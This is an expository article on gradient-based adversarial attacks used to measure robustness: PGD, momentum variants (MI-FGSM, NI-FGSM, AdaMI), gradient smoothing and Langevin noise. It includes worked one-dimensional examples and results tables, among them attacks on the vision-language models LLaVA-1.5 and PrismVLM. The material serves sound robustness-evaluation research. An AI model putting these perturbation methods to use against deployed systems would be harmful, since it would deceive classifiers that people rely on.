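# Momentum and noise-injected gradient attacks for evaluating adversarial robustness

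## How an iterative gradient attack measures robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Evaluators search for such inputs because the share of inputs on which the search succeeds measures how fragile the model is. They usually follow the gradient of the model's loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error fastest. The plain version of this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still describes as the standard tool for evaluating robustness. Momentum attacks modify PGD by carrying gradients from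 earlier steps into the current step, and noise-injected attacks modify it by adding fresh random noise at every step.

### The search problem

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score (a logit) for each of K classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when p(y) is near 1, and it grows as p(y) falls.

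An evaluation also needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal here is any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label. The attacker's capability is limited by the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. If δ is the change to the input, the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a 28-by-28 greyscale image, a change of 0.3 to each of the 784 pixels has an ℓ∞ size of 0.3 and an ℓ2 size of 8.4, so a value of ε can be interpreted only if its norm is given. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails within such limits will almost certainly fail under more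 realistic conditions too.

The attack then tries to solve a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

An evaluator wants to know whether the predicted label changes, but the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. The attack therefore uses the loss as an imperfect surrogate. For example, if the first of three classes is correct, a point with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 is classified correctly with a loss of 0.92, while a point with probabilities 0.45, 0.55 and 0 is misclassified with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that kept whichever point had the higher loss would discard the misclassified one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that attacks built on such surrogate losses overestimate the robustness of trained classifiers.

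### From one step to PGD

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the loss near x by a straight line: L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The term g·δ is a sum of products gᵢδᵢ, one for each pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit every δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the best choice for each pixel is to go all the way in the direction that raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

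x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

The linear approximation of the loss increases by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the largest increase possible within the ℓ∞ limit. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to all pixels jointly, so the steepest step, ε · g/‖g‖₂, changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

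The same sum explains why random noise alone is a poor attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero. If all 784 gradient entries of the small greyscale image had equal magnitude, the sign step would raise the linearised loss by 784 units, while random-sign noise of the same size would typically shift it up or down by about 28.

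For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear near an input, so the linear approximation can be very inaccurate over a step of size ε.

The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this iterated form, now usually called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method:

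x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, a step size of 1, and the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, or 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose that number by rule of thumb, as enough to reach the ε limit with a manageable amount of computation. Taking several steps can work much better than taking one. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked the image classifier Inception v3 using its own gradients. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and I-FGSM on all of them.

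PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, begins at a random point within the budget instead of at x itself. Each step then has the same two parts:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the pixel-by-pixel clipping used in I-FGSM. For an ℓ2 budget, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. Carlini and colleagues regard I-FGSM and PGD as nearly identical apart from the random start and advise against running both and counting them as two tests.

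A random start also makes it worthwhile to repeat the attack. Each restart begins from another random point, and the evaluator keeps the worst outcome for each input. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) checked for a misclassification at every step of every restart and counted an input towards robust accuracy only if it found none. This amounts to keeping the best iterate, the most damaging input found during a run, which may not be the last. However, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point even when an earlier point was adversarial and the last was not.

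An attack's computation is easiest to measure by the number of gradients computed per input, called the gradient budget. Mądry and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) that they had made more robust through adversarial training, which means training on the outputs of an attack. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. The gradient counts below are the number of steps multiplied by the number of restarts.

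| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Gradients per input | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The model is the same in every row. Increasing the number of gradients from 40 to 2,000 lowered its measured robustness by 3.9 percentage points. If a new attack beats PGD but uses more gradients, the extra gradients alone may explain its advantage.

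### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can only give an upper bound on this figure, because it may miss some of the inputs on which the model is vulnerable. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input, but a failed search does not rule out an adversarial example that the search missed. For the digit network in the table, true robust accuracy is at most 89.3%.

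Drawing more random samples does little to close the gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of detecting the failure. A failure region, a connected set of inputs within the budget on which the model is wrong, can be very small in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even a modestly sized network is often computationally intractable.

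*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. These lower figures are still upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Pintor and colleagues likewise caution that an evaluation can pass all their checks for faulty attacks and still miss failures that a stronger attack would find.

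When two attacks are run on the same model with the same ε and gradient budget, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy gives the tighter bound on the model's robustness.

### Where a plain run stops short

Plain iteration moves uphill from the current point, so it can reach a poor local maximum, where every small allowed step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues gave this as the weakness of I-FGSM and their reason for adding momentum. How much this matters is disputed. Mądry and colleagues found that runs from many random starts ended at similar loss values, though they acknowledged that isolated and much higher maxima might exist.

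A bad step size can also keep a run from reaching the maximum. The sign step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full α, however close the maximum is, so a large α can carry the input back and forth across it. A small α may not reach it in the steps available. The MNIST attack in the table used α = 0.01, so 40 steps move a pixel by at most 0.4. The allowed interval for a mid-grey pixel is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at the wrong end cannot cross it in 40 steps, but can in 100. Croce and Hein name the fixed step size as one of the two main reasons why PGD overestimates robustness. Pintor and colleagues point to published evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps.

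The other reason in Croce and Hein's account is a vanishing gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p(y) − 1)∇z(y) + Σ p(i)∇z(i), summed over the wrong classes i,

where z(i) is the logit of class i. When the model is very confident, p(y) is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so both parts shrink towards nothing, and a computer with limited precision rounds them to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, and the input stays where it is. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published image classifier for which nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, but it brought the gradient back and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise treats floating-point error as a cause of overestimated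 robustness, and its list of attacks prone to overestimation includes the momentum attack alongside FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD.

A gradient can also be present but misleading. Some models add randomness when they classify, and some training methods leave a loss surface so rough that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Gradient masking is the general term for gradients that are useless to an attacker, whether absent or misleading. One way to detect it is to run an attack that uses no gradients, which should do worse than PGD if the gradients are useful. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports this comparison for a range of kernel classifiers. The gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD on every type except the Laplace RFC, which the paper lists as a case of gradient masking.

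Momentum and noise address only some of these problems. Momentum should carry a run past a poor local maximum and steady a direction that swings from step to step. Adding noise to the input can also move a run out of a poor maximum, and averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the input (gradient smoothing) should help where the surface is rough. Neither method fixes a vanished gradient, because on a flat stretch momentum only adds up zeros and noise moves the input at random until it reaches a slope. Neither determines the step size. A saturated cross-entropy calls for a different loss or rescaled logits, and using momentum instead may produce the same inflated robustness figure with more computation.

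PGD already contains some noise. Durgule's attack draws the starting point uniformly from within the budget, and every later update is deterministic, so two runs from the same start follow the same path. Per-iteration noise is drawn afresh at each step, so runs from the same start can end in different places. A Langevin attack, for instance, adds Gaussian noise to the input itself throughout the run. Comparing a noisy attack with PGD therefore means comparing two ways of using randomness, and running PGD without restarts would bias the comparison against it.

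### White-box and transfer testing

In a white-box attack, the evaluator uses the gradients of the model under test. In a transfer attack, the evaluator computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the model under test. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, but the success rate is usually lower. With the strongest PGD setting in the table, Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% robust accuracy for the digit network using its own gradients and 95.7% using those of an independently trained copy. A good result against transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker, whereas Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to attackers with less knowledge.

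The ranking of two attacks can also reverse between the two settings. Dong and colleagues computed adversarial images on Inception v3, where I-FGSM succeeded on 100% and FGSM on 72.3%. When they tested the same images on a related classifier, Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded on only 22.8% and FGSM on 28.2%. They attribute the reversal to plain iteration fitting the perturbation too closely to the substitute. An improvement shown in one setting therefore has to be tested separately in the other.

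Transfer attacks can also be used to check a white-box attack, which uses the model's own gradients. An attacker with full access can do anything a transfer attacker can, so the white-box attack should find at least as many failures. If the transfer attack finds more, Carlini and colleagues advise examining the inputs on which only the transfer attack succeeded and working out why the white-box attack missed them.

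## Adding momentum to the attack

Polyak introduced momentum to numerical optimisation in 1964. A momentum method keeps part of its earlier motion at each step, so a brief change of slope does not reverse its direction. Dong and colleagues added momentum to I-FGSM to create the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). Both methods compute one gradient per step, so they use the same number of gradients when run for the same number of steps.

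### The MI-FGSM update

The attack starts at the clean input x with an accumulated gradient of zero, g₀ = 0. Each step then has two parts:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over from one step to the next. Dong and colleagues set the step size α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so no pixel can leave the budget and clipping is needed only to keep pixels in the valid range. However, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. With ε = 16 and T = 10, α is 1.6, and a pixel that takes one of its ten steps in the wrong direction ends 12.8 levels from its original value instead of 16.

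Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, gives every gradient a norm of 1. Dong and colleagues added this step because they noticed that the scale of the gradients varied between iterations. The cross-entropy loss accounts for some of that variation. In a two-class model, its gradient is proportional to 1 − p(y), so if the logits change at the same rate, the gradient at p(y) = 0.5 is 500 times as large as at p(y) = 0.999. Without the division, one late gradient could outweigh everything the attack had accumulated before it.

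MI-FGSM accumulates the normalised gradients before taking the sign, so the relative sizes of their entries affect the direction of each step. Suppose an input has two pixels, μ is 1, and the first two normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1). Their sum is (1.5, 0.3), so the second step moves both pixels up. The plain attack would move the second pixel down on that step because its current gradient is slightly negative. Adding the signs instead would give (2, 0) and leave the second pixel unchanged on that step.

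A gradient computed k steps ago has weight μᵏ. With μ = 0, the attack uses only the current gradient and is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 1, it follows the unweighted sum of all gradients so far. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has weight 1/8, and all the earlier gradients together have less weight than the current one. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1, close to the value at which their transfer attacks succeeded most often.

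Normalisation divides by zero when the gradient is exactly zero, so an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator. Even with this constant, a run that starts in a flat region of the loss never moves. A run that reaches a flat region later continues in its old direction at the full step size, because the accumulated gradient still has a sign. Normalisation also gives a weight of 1 to a gradient that is mostly rounding error, so it does not fix a saturated loss.

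For an ℓ2 budget, the accumulation stays the same and a step of fixed length replaces the sign step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂.

Each pixel now moves in proportion to its accumulated gradient. With α = ε/T, the attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps point in the same direction. For example, ten steps of length 1, five in one direction and five at right angles to it, end only about 7.1 from the start. The targeted versions step to reduce the loss for the chosen wrong label, so the plus sign in front of α becomes a minus.

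### Momentum on the positions

Polyak's original heavy-ball method stores no gradients. It adds a fraction β of the last movement to the current step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α∇ₓL(xₜ, y) + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, also applies momentum to the positions. In *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared this form, the heavy-ball method, with accumulating gradients. Without a perturbation budget or the sign function, and with a constant step size α, the heavy-ball method is identical to accumulating unnormalised gradients with decay factor β, because the last movement is exactly α times the previous accumulated gradient. Either the sign function or clipping breaks this equivalence. Long and colleagues conclude that convergence results for the heavy-ball method do not carry over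 to MI-FGSM.

MI-FGSM moves a pixel by α however large its accumulated gradient is, so momentum can change only the direction of a step. Momentum on the positions also changes the step's length. If the gradient term adds α in the same direction at every step, the step length grows towards α/(1 − β), which is 10α for β = 0.9.

Position-based momentum and MI-FGSM also differ when a pixel reaches the edge of the budget. Clipping holds the pixel still, so its last movement, and therefore its position-based momentum, is zero, but in MI-FGSM its accumulated gradient keeps growing. If the gradient then reverses, a position-based attack moves the pixel back at once. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 must first cancel the accumulated gradient, which takes more than ten steps after ten equal gradients. This difference matters in long runs with large steps, but not with α = ε/T and a clean start, because then no pixel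 reaches the edge of the budget before the last step.

### Looking ahead

Nesterov's version of momentum computes the gradient at the point to which the existing momentum would carry the input. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into MI-FGSM and called the attack NI-FGSM. Each step begins with a provisional jump:

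x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The cost is still one gradient per step. Lin and colleagues argue that the look-ahead corrects the accumulated gradient before the attack acts on it, which should help the run to leave a poor local maximum sooner. Li (2021), in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism*, gives an equivalent form for unconstrained optimisation that explains the correction. For a loss that the attacker wants to increase, and with x now standing for the look-ahead points, the velocity v follows

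vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + α∇L(xₜ) + αμ[∇L(xₜ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁)].

The term in square brackets is the change in the gradient since the last step, so it gives approximate information about the curvature of the loss. If the slope is flattening, the term slows the attack's movement before the slope reverses. Li reports that an attack using this form has a higher average success rate than PGD. That attack also varies its step size on a repeating schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Nesterov momentum.

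The length of NI-FGSM's provisional jump depends on how the gradient is normalised. If each gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute entries, as in the formula, the jump after ten steps with μ = 1 and α = 1.6 totals at most 16 grey levels over the whole image. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values, so the jump averages at most 0.00006 levels per value, compared with 1.6 for the step itself, and the look-ahead point is almost the same as the current point. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead makes the jump 268,203 times as long. This choice does not affect MI-FGSM, which takes the sign afterwards, but anyone who runs NI-FGSM should check which version the code uses.

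### A one-dimensional example

In a one-dimensional example, the clean input is x = 0, ε is 10, α is 1, and each run starts at x = 0.5. The loss is 0 at the clean input, rises with slope 1 up to x = 3, falls with slope 1 to x = 4, and then rises with slope 1 again. The model fails when the loss exceeds 5, which happens beyond x = 7. In one dimension, dividing a gradient by its ℓ1 norm reduces it to its sign, +1 or −1.

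| Update rule | Positions after each step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (μ = 0) | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, … | Never fails |
| MI-FGSM, μ = 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5, … | Never fails |
| MI-FGSM, μ = 1 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | Fails on step 7 |
| NI-FGSM, μ = 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | Fails on step 9 |
| Sign step plus 0.9 of the last movement | 1.5, 3.4, 4.11, 5.75, 8.22 | Fails on step 5 |

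The plain attack steps over the peak at x = 3 to 3.5, where the gradient is negative, so it turns back and then alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 indefinitely. With momentum (μ = 1), the accumulated gradient is 3 when the attack reaches 3.5. The negative gradient there reduces it to 2, which is still positive, so the attack continues to 4.5, where the loss is rising again.

With μ = 0.5, the accumulated gradient is only 1.75 when the run reaches the dip. The next update halves this to 0.875 and adds −1, giving −0.125, so the run turns back. A longer approach would not help, because at μ = 0.5 the earlier gradients can never outweigh the current one. After three rising steps, the run crosses the dip only if μ + μ² + μ³ exceeds 1, which requires μ above about 0.54. Even with μ = 1, the run would turn back if the dip were three steps long, because the accumulated gradient would fall from 3 to 0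 and then become negative.

NI-FGSM with μ = 0.5 crosses the same dip. On its first approach, the look-ahead point is 3.25, where the loss is falling, so the run moves back to 1.5. On the second approach, the accumulated gradient is smaller and the look-ahead point is 2.94, just short of the peak, so the run continues to 3.5. The next look-ahead point is 4.22, beyond the dip. A slightly different starting point could have changed this result.

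The attack can also succeed without momentum. A plain attack with step size 2 visits 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 and succeeds on the fourth step. A restart from any point above 4 also succeeds. The example shows how momentum can help an attack escape a poor maximum, but not that it does so with less computation than a better step size or a few restarts.

Momentum can also carry a run past a failure. Suppose the first peak is now the higher one. The loss rises with slope 3 to 9 at x = 3, falls with slope 3 to 3 at x = 5, and rises with slope 0.2 to 4 at x = 10. The model still fails when the loss exceeds 5. The plain attack finds a failure on step 2, at x = 2.5, and then alternates between 2.5 and 3.5, both with a loss of 7.5. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 also passes through both points, but its momentum carries it across the wider dip. After ten steps it is at x = 10, where the loss is 4 and the model is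 correct.

MI-FGSM as Dong and colleagues published it returns the final point, so here it would report no failure even though it had already found two. Keeping the best iterate avoids this. In MI-FGSM, this takes only one extra run of the model, at the last point, because the attack already runs the model at every other point to compute the gradient. NI-FGSM computes its gradients at the look-ahead points, so checking the iterates takes an extra run of the model at each step, but no extra gradient computation.

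### Adaptive step sizes

Several later attacks replace the sign function, which moves every pixel equally far, with a scaling that depends on each pixel's gradient history. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) observe that the sign function is itself a per-pixel scaling, since sign(h) = h/√(h²) for a nonzero gradient entry h. PGD is therefore projected gradient ascent with each pixel's step divided by the size of its current gradient.

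AdaGrad, a standard method for training models, replaces h² with the average of all the squared gradients so far and shrinks the step size as α/√t. If a pixel's first three gradients are 4, 1 and 1, the average of their squares is 6. On the third step, PGD moves the pixel by the full step size, while AdaGrad moves it by 1/√6, or about 0.41, of its current step size.

Tao and colleagues apply the same idea to the accumulated gradient of MI-FGSM. Their attack, AdaMI, keeps a running average v of its squared entries for each pixel i:

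vₜ₊₁,ᵢ = β · vₜ,ᵢ + (1 − β) · (gₜ₊₁,ᵢ)²

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = Π(xₜ,ᵢ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁,ᵢ / √vₜ₊₁,ᵢ).

The values v form the diagonal of what the paper calls an adaptive matrix. Before taking the square roots, the algorithm adds a tiny constant to each value to avoid division by zero. With β = 0, v is the current square and the step is the same as in MI-FGSM. Suppose instead that β = 0.9 and a pixel's accumulated gradient stays at 3 until v settles at 9, then drops to 1 because recent gradients disagree. The new v is 8.2, and the pixel moves by about 0.35 of the step size instead of the full step it would take in MI-FGSM, so AdaMI can slow down near a peak.

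Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, had earlier based an attack on Adam, another training method, which averages both the gradients and their squares. They wanted to stop the oscillation that a constant step size causes near a maximum. With their settings, the step size falls by about two thirds over ten iterations. They also had to drop the sign function. Adam's scaling divides by a positive number, which never changes a sign, so taking the sign afterwards would have brought back the direction of MI-FGSM.

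Tao and colleagues provide the clearest white-box evidence for adaptive scaling. They attacked LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, two models that answer questions about images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of questions about text in images. In two rows, the prompt also included text that software had read from the image.

| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | AdaMI |
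|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, question and extracted text | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| PrismVLM, question and extracted text | 61.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |

Replacing PGD with MI-FGSM changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and in one row PGD was slightly stronger. Replacing the sign with the adaptive matrix lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 to 7.1 points, so most of the gain came from the scaling, not the momentum. Tuning may account for part of the gain, since Tao and colleagues chose β by grid search but ran the older attacks with their standard settings. On an image classifier, ten steps took 23.8 seconds with AdaMI and 20.9 seconds with MI-FGSM. Tao and colleagues also note that MI-FGSM can outperform AdaMI when the number of steps is small, because its steps are larger.

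### What the convergence proofs cover

Long and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no convergence analysis existed for MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM. The available proofs concern modified attacks, and some of the proofs' assumptions fit deep networks better than others.

In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) propose an attack that averages past gradients, finds the corner of the ℓ∞ budget furthest in that direction, and moves a fraction of the way towards it. This step always stays within the budget, so the attack needs no projection. Without assuming that the loss has a single peak, they prove that the best point of a T-step run approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√T. At a stationary point, no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. Poor local maxima are also stationary points, so the proof does not guarantee that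 the attack will escape them.

The proof also does not show that momentum helps. It treats the difference between the averaged gradient and the current one as an error, and the bound grows with the momentum coefficient β through the factor √((3 − β)/(1 − β)). At β = 0.9 the bound is 2.6 times as large as without momentum. The main assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient cannot change abruptly between nearby inputs. Chen and colleagues concede that deep networks in general do not satisfy this assumption, but cite evidence that batch normalisation, a common type of network layer, makes the loss much smoother. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) adds that adversarial training also smooths the loss. It also cites a faster rate of 1/T for smooth losses under some norm limits, but this rate does not hold for ℓ∞.

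In Chen and colleagues' targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, PGD needed 8.7 iterations on average, MI-FGSM 5.0 and the new attack 4.8. All three succeeded on every image, so the comparison shows a difference in speed, not in the number of failures found. It also lacks a version of the new attack without momentum. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) compared versions with and without momentum in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes. Ten steps at their largest budget reduced a ResNet-56 classifier's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% without momentum and 92.13% with it. They report no significant gain from momentum on this network or on logistic regression. They also report that the version without momentum did better on a vision transformer, but the ten-step accuracies listed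 for that model are identical to the ResNet-56 figures, which suggests a copying error. Both versions were weak attacks at these budgets, so the test could show only a small difference between them.

The proofs for adaptive momentum attacks drop the smoothness assumption but require the loss to be concave within the budget. Any local maximum of a concave loss is also the global maximum, so this requirement excludes the poor local maxima that led Dong and colleagues to add momentum.

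Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI approaches the maximum of a concave loss with bounded gradients. A network built from the usual layers meets the gradient condition on a bounded set of inputs. They justify assuming concavity by arguing that the budget is small and that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the clean input. The first loss in the one-dimensional example also ends higher than it starts, but it is not concave because it has a dip.

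The AdaMI theorem also bounds the loss at the average of all the iterates, while the algorithm returns the last one. It requires μ to shrink by a factor λ at every step, but the experiments use λ = 0.999, so μ barely changes over ten steps. With this λ, the 1/(1 − λ)² in one term of the proof equals a million, which makes the bound after ten steps too loose to be informative about the result.

Long and colleagues prove a similar result for an attack with momentum on the positions and adaptive step sizes, again assuming concavity and bounded gradients. They show that regret, the total shortfall from the maximum loss over all T steps, grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. They point out that removing the momentum leaves this worst-case rate unchanged. The theorem also requires a shrinking step size, whereas their experiments used a constant one.

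They also tested white-box attacks on four image classifiers. MI-FGSM succeeded on 97.9% to 100% of images, and the new attack succeeded slightly less often on all four classifiers, at 96.1% to 99.3%.

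## Adding noise at every step

Noise injection, the other change to PGD, covers two methods. Gradient smoothing adds noise only to temporary copies of the input, so the attack climbs a smoothed version of the loss. A Langevin attack adds noise to the input itself, so the next step starts from the noisy position. This attack samples inputs at random, and is more likely to draw those with a high loss.

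### Gradient smoothing

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, designed a smoothed version of I-FGSM for transfer attacks. Each step averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the current input:

Gₜ = (1/m) Σ ∇ₓL(xₜ + ξᵢ, y), summed over i = 1, …, m

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(Gₜ)).

Each ξᵢ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The average Gₜ estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss L_σ(x) = E[L(x + ξ, y)], the mean loss over noisy copies of x. The attack therefore searches for an input whose noisy copies also have a high loss.

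Wu and colleagues argue that a trained network's gradient fluctuates over short distances in ways that other networks do not share. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they found that the averaged gradient of one network became closer in direction to the ordinary gradient of another as m increased. Adversarial images made with smoothed gradients also stayed adversarial more often than those made with plain gradients after rotation, blur, JPEG compression or added Gaussian noise, even though the smoothed loss accounts only for Gaussian noise.

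Smoothing can remove a poor local maximum. In the one-dimensional example, smoothing with σ = 1 removes the dip that trapped the plain attack, because the average slope stays positive throughout. Smoothing can also remove a real failure. Suppose the loss is zero except on two flat-topped peaks that lie far apart, one with height 8 and width 0.1, the other with height 6 and width 5. Smoothing with σ = 1 almost eliminates the higher peak, reducing its maximum to about 0.3, while the wider peak still reaches about 5.9.

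Wu and colleagues found that a small σ leaves the fluctuations in place and a large one biases the gradient. In their single-step attacks, the best value was about 15 grey levels (out of 255) when ResNet-18 was the substitute model and about 20 for DenseNet-161. At σ = 15, the noise changes about a third of the pixels by more than 15 levels, the whole perturbation budget in many of their tests. The attack therefore computes many of its gradients at points outside the budget, but it remains valid because it clips the input it returns.

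Each smoothed step requires m gradients. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues allowed both attacks 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 steps of one grey level, while the smoothed attack took five steps of five levels with m = 20. Averaging 20 copies reduces the random error in the gradient to about 22% of its single-copy value, and halving that error would take 80 copies. As with NI-FGSM, keeping the best iterate requires an extra run of the model at each step.

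### The Langevin update

Langevin dynamics comes from physics, where it describes a particle that a force pushes in one direction while random collisions knock it about. In statistics, it is a way to draw samples from a probability density p(x). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, gives the standard update:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇log p(xₜ) + √(2η) · ξₜ.

Here η is a step size and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. After enough small steps, the positions are approximately samples from p.

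For an attack, the natural choice of density is p(x) ∝ exp(L(x, y)/T) within the perturbation budget and zero outside it. T is now a temperature, not the number of steps. The gradient of log p is ∇L/T, so the unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 drops out. Writing α for η/T and adding the projection gives the Langevin attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α∇ₓL(xₜ, y) + √(2αT) · ξₜ).

At temperature T = 0, the attack is projected gradient ascent without the sign function. At a very high T, the gradient has little effect and the attack moves almost at random within the perturbation budget.

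To see where this density comes from, imagine a large number of runs at once and let p be their density. The gradient carries runs uphill, which produces a flow of p∇L. The noise spreads runs from crowded areas to emptier ones, which produces a flow of −T∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

p∇L = T∇p.

Dividing by Tp gives ∇log p = ∇L/T, and therefore p ∝ exp(L/T).

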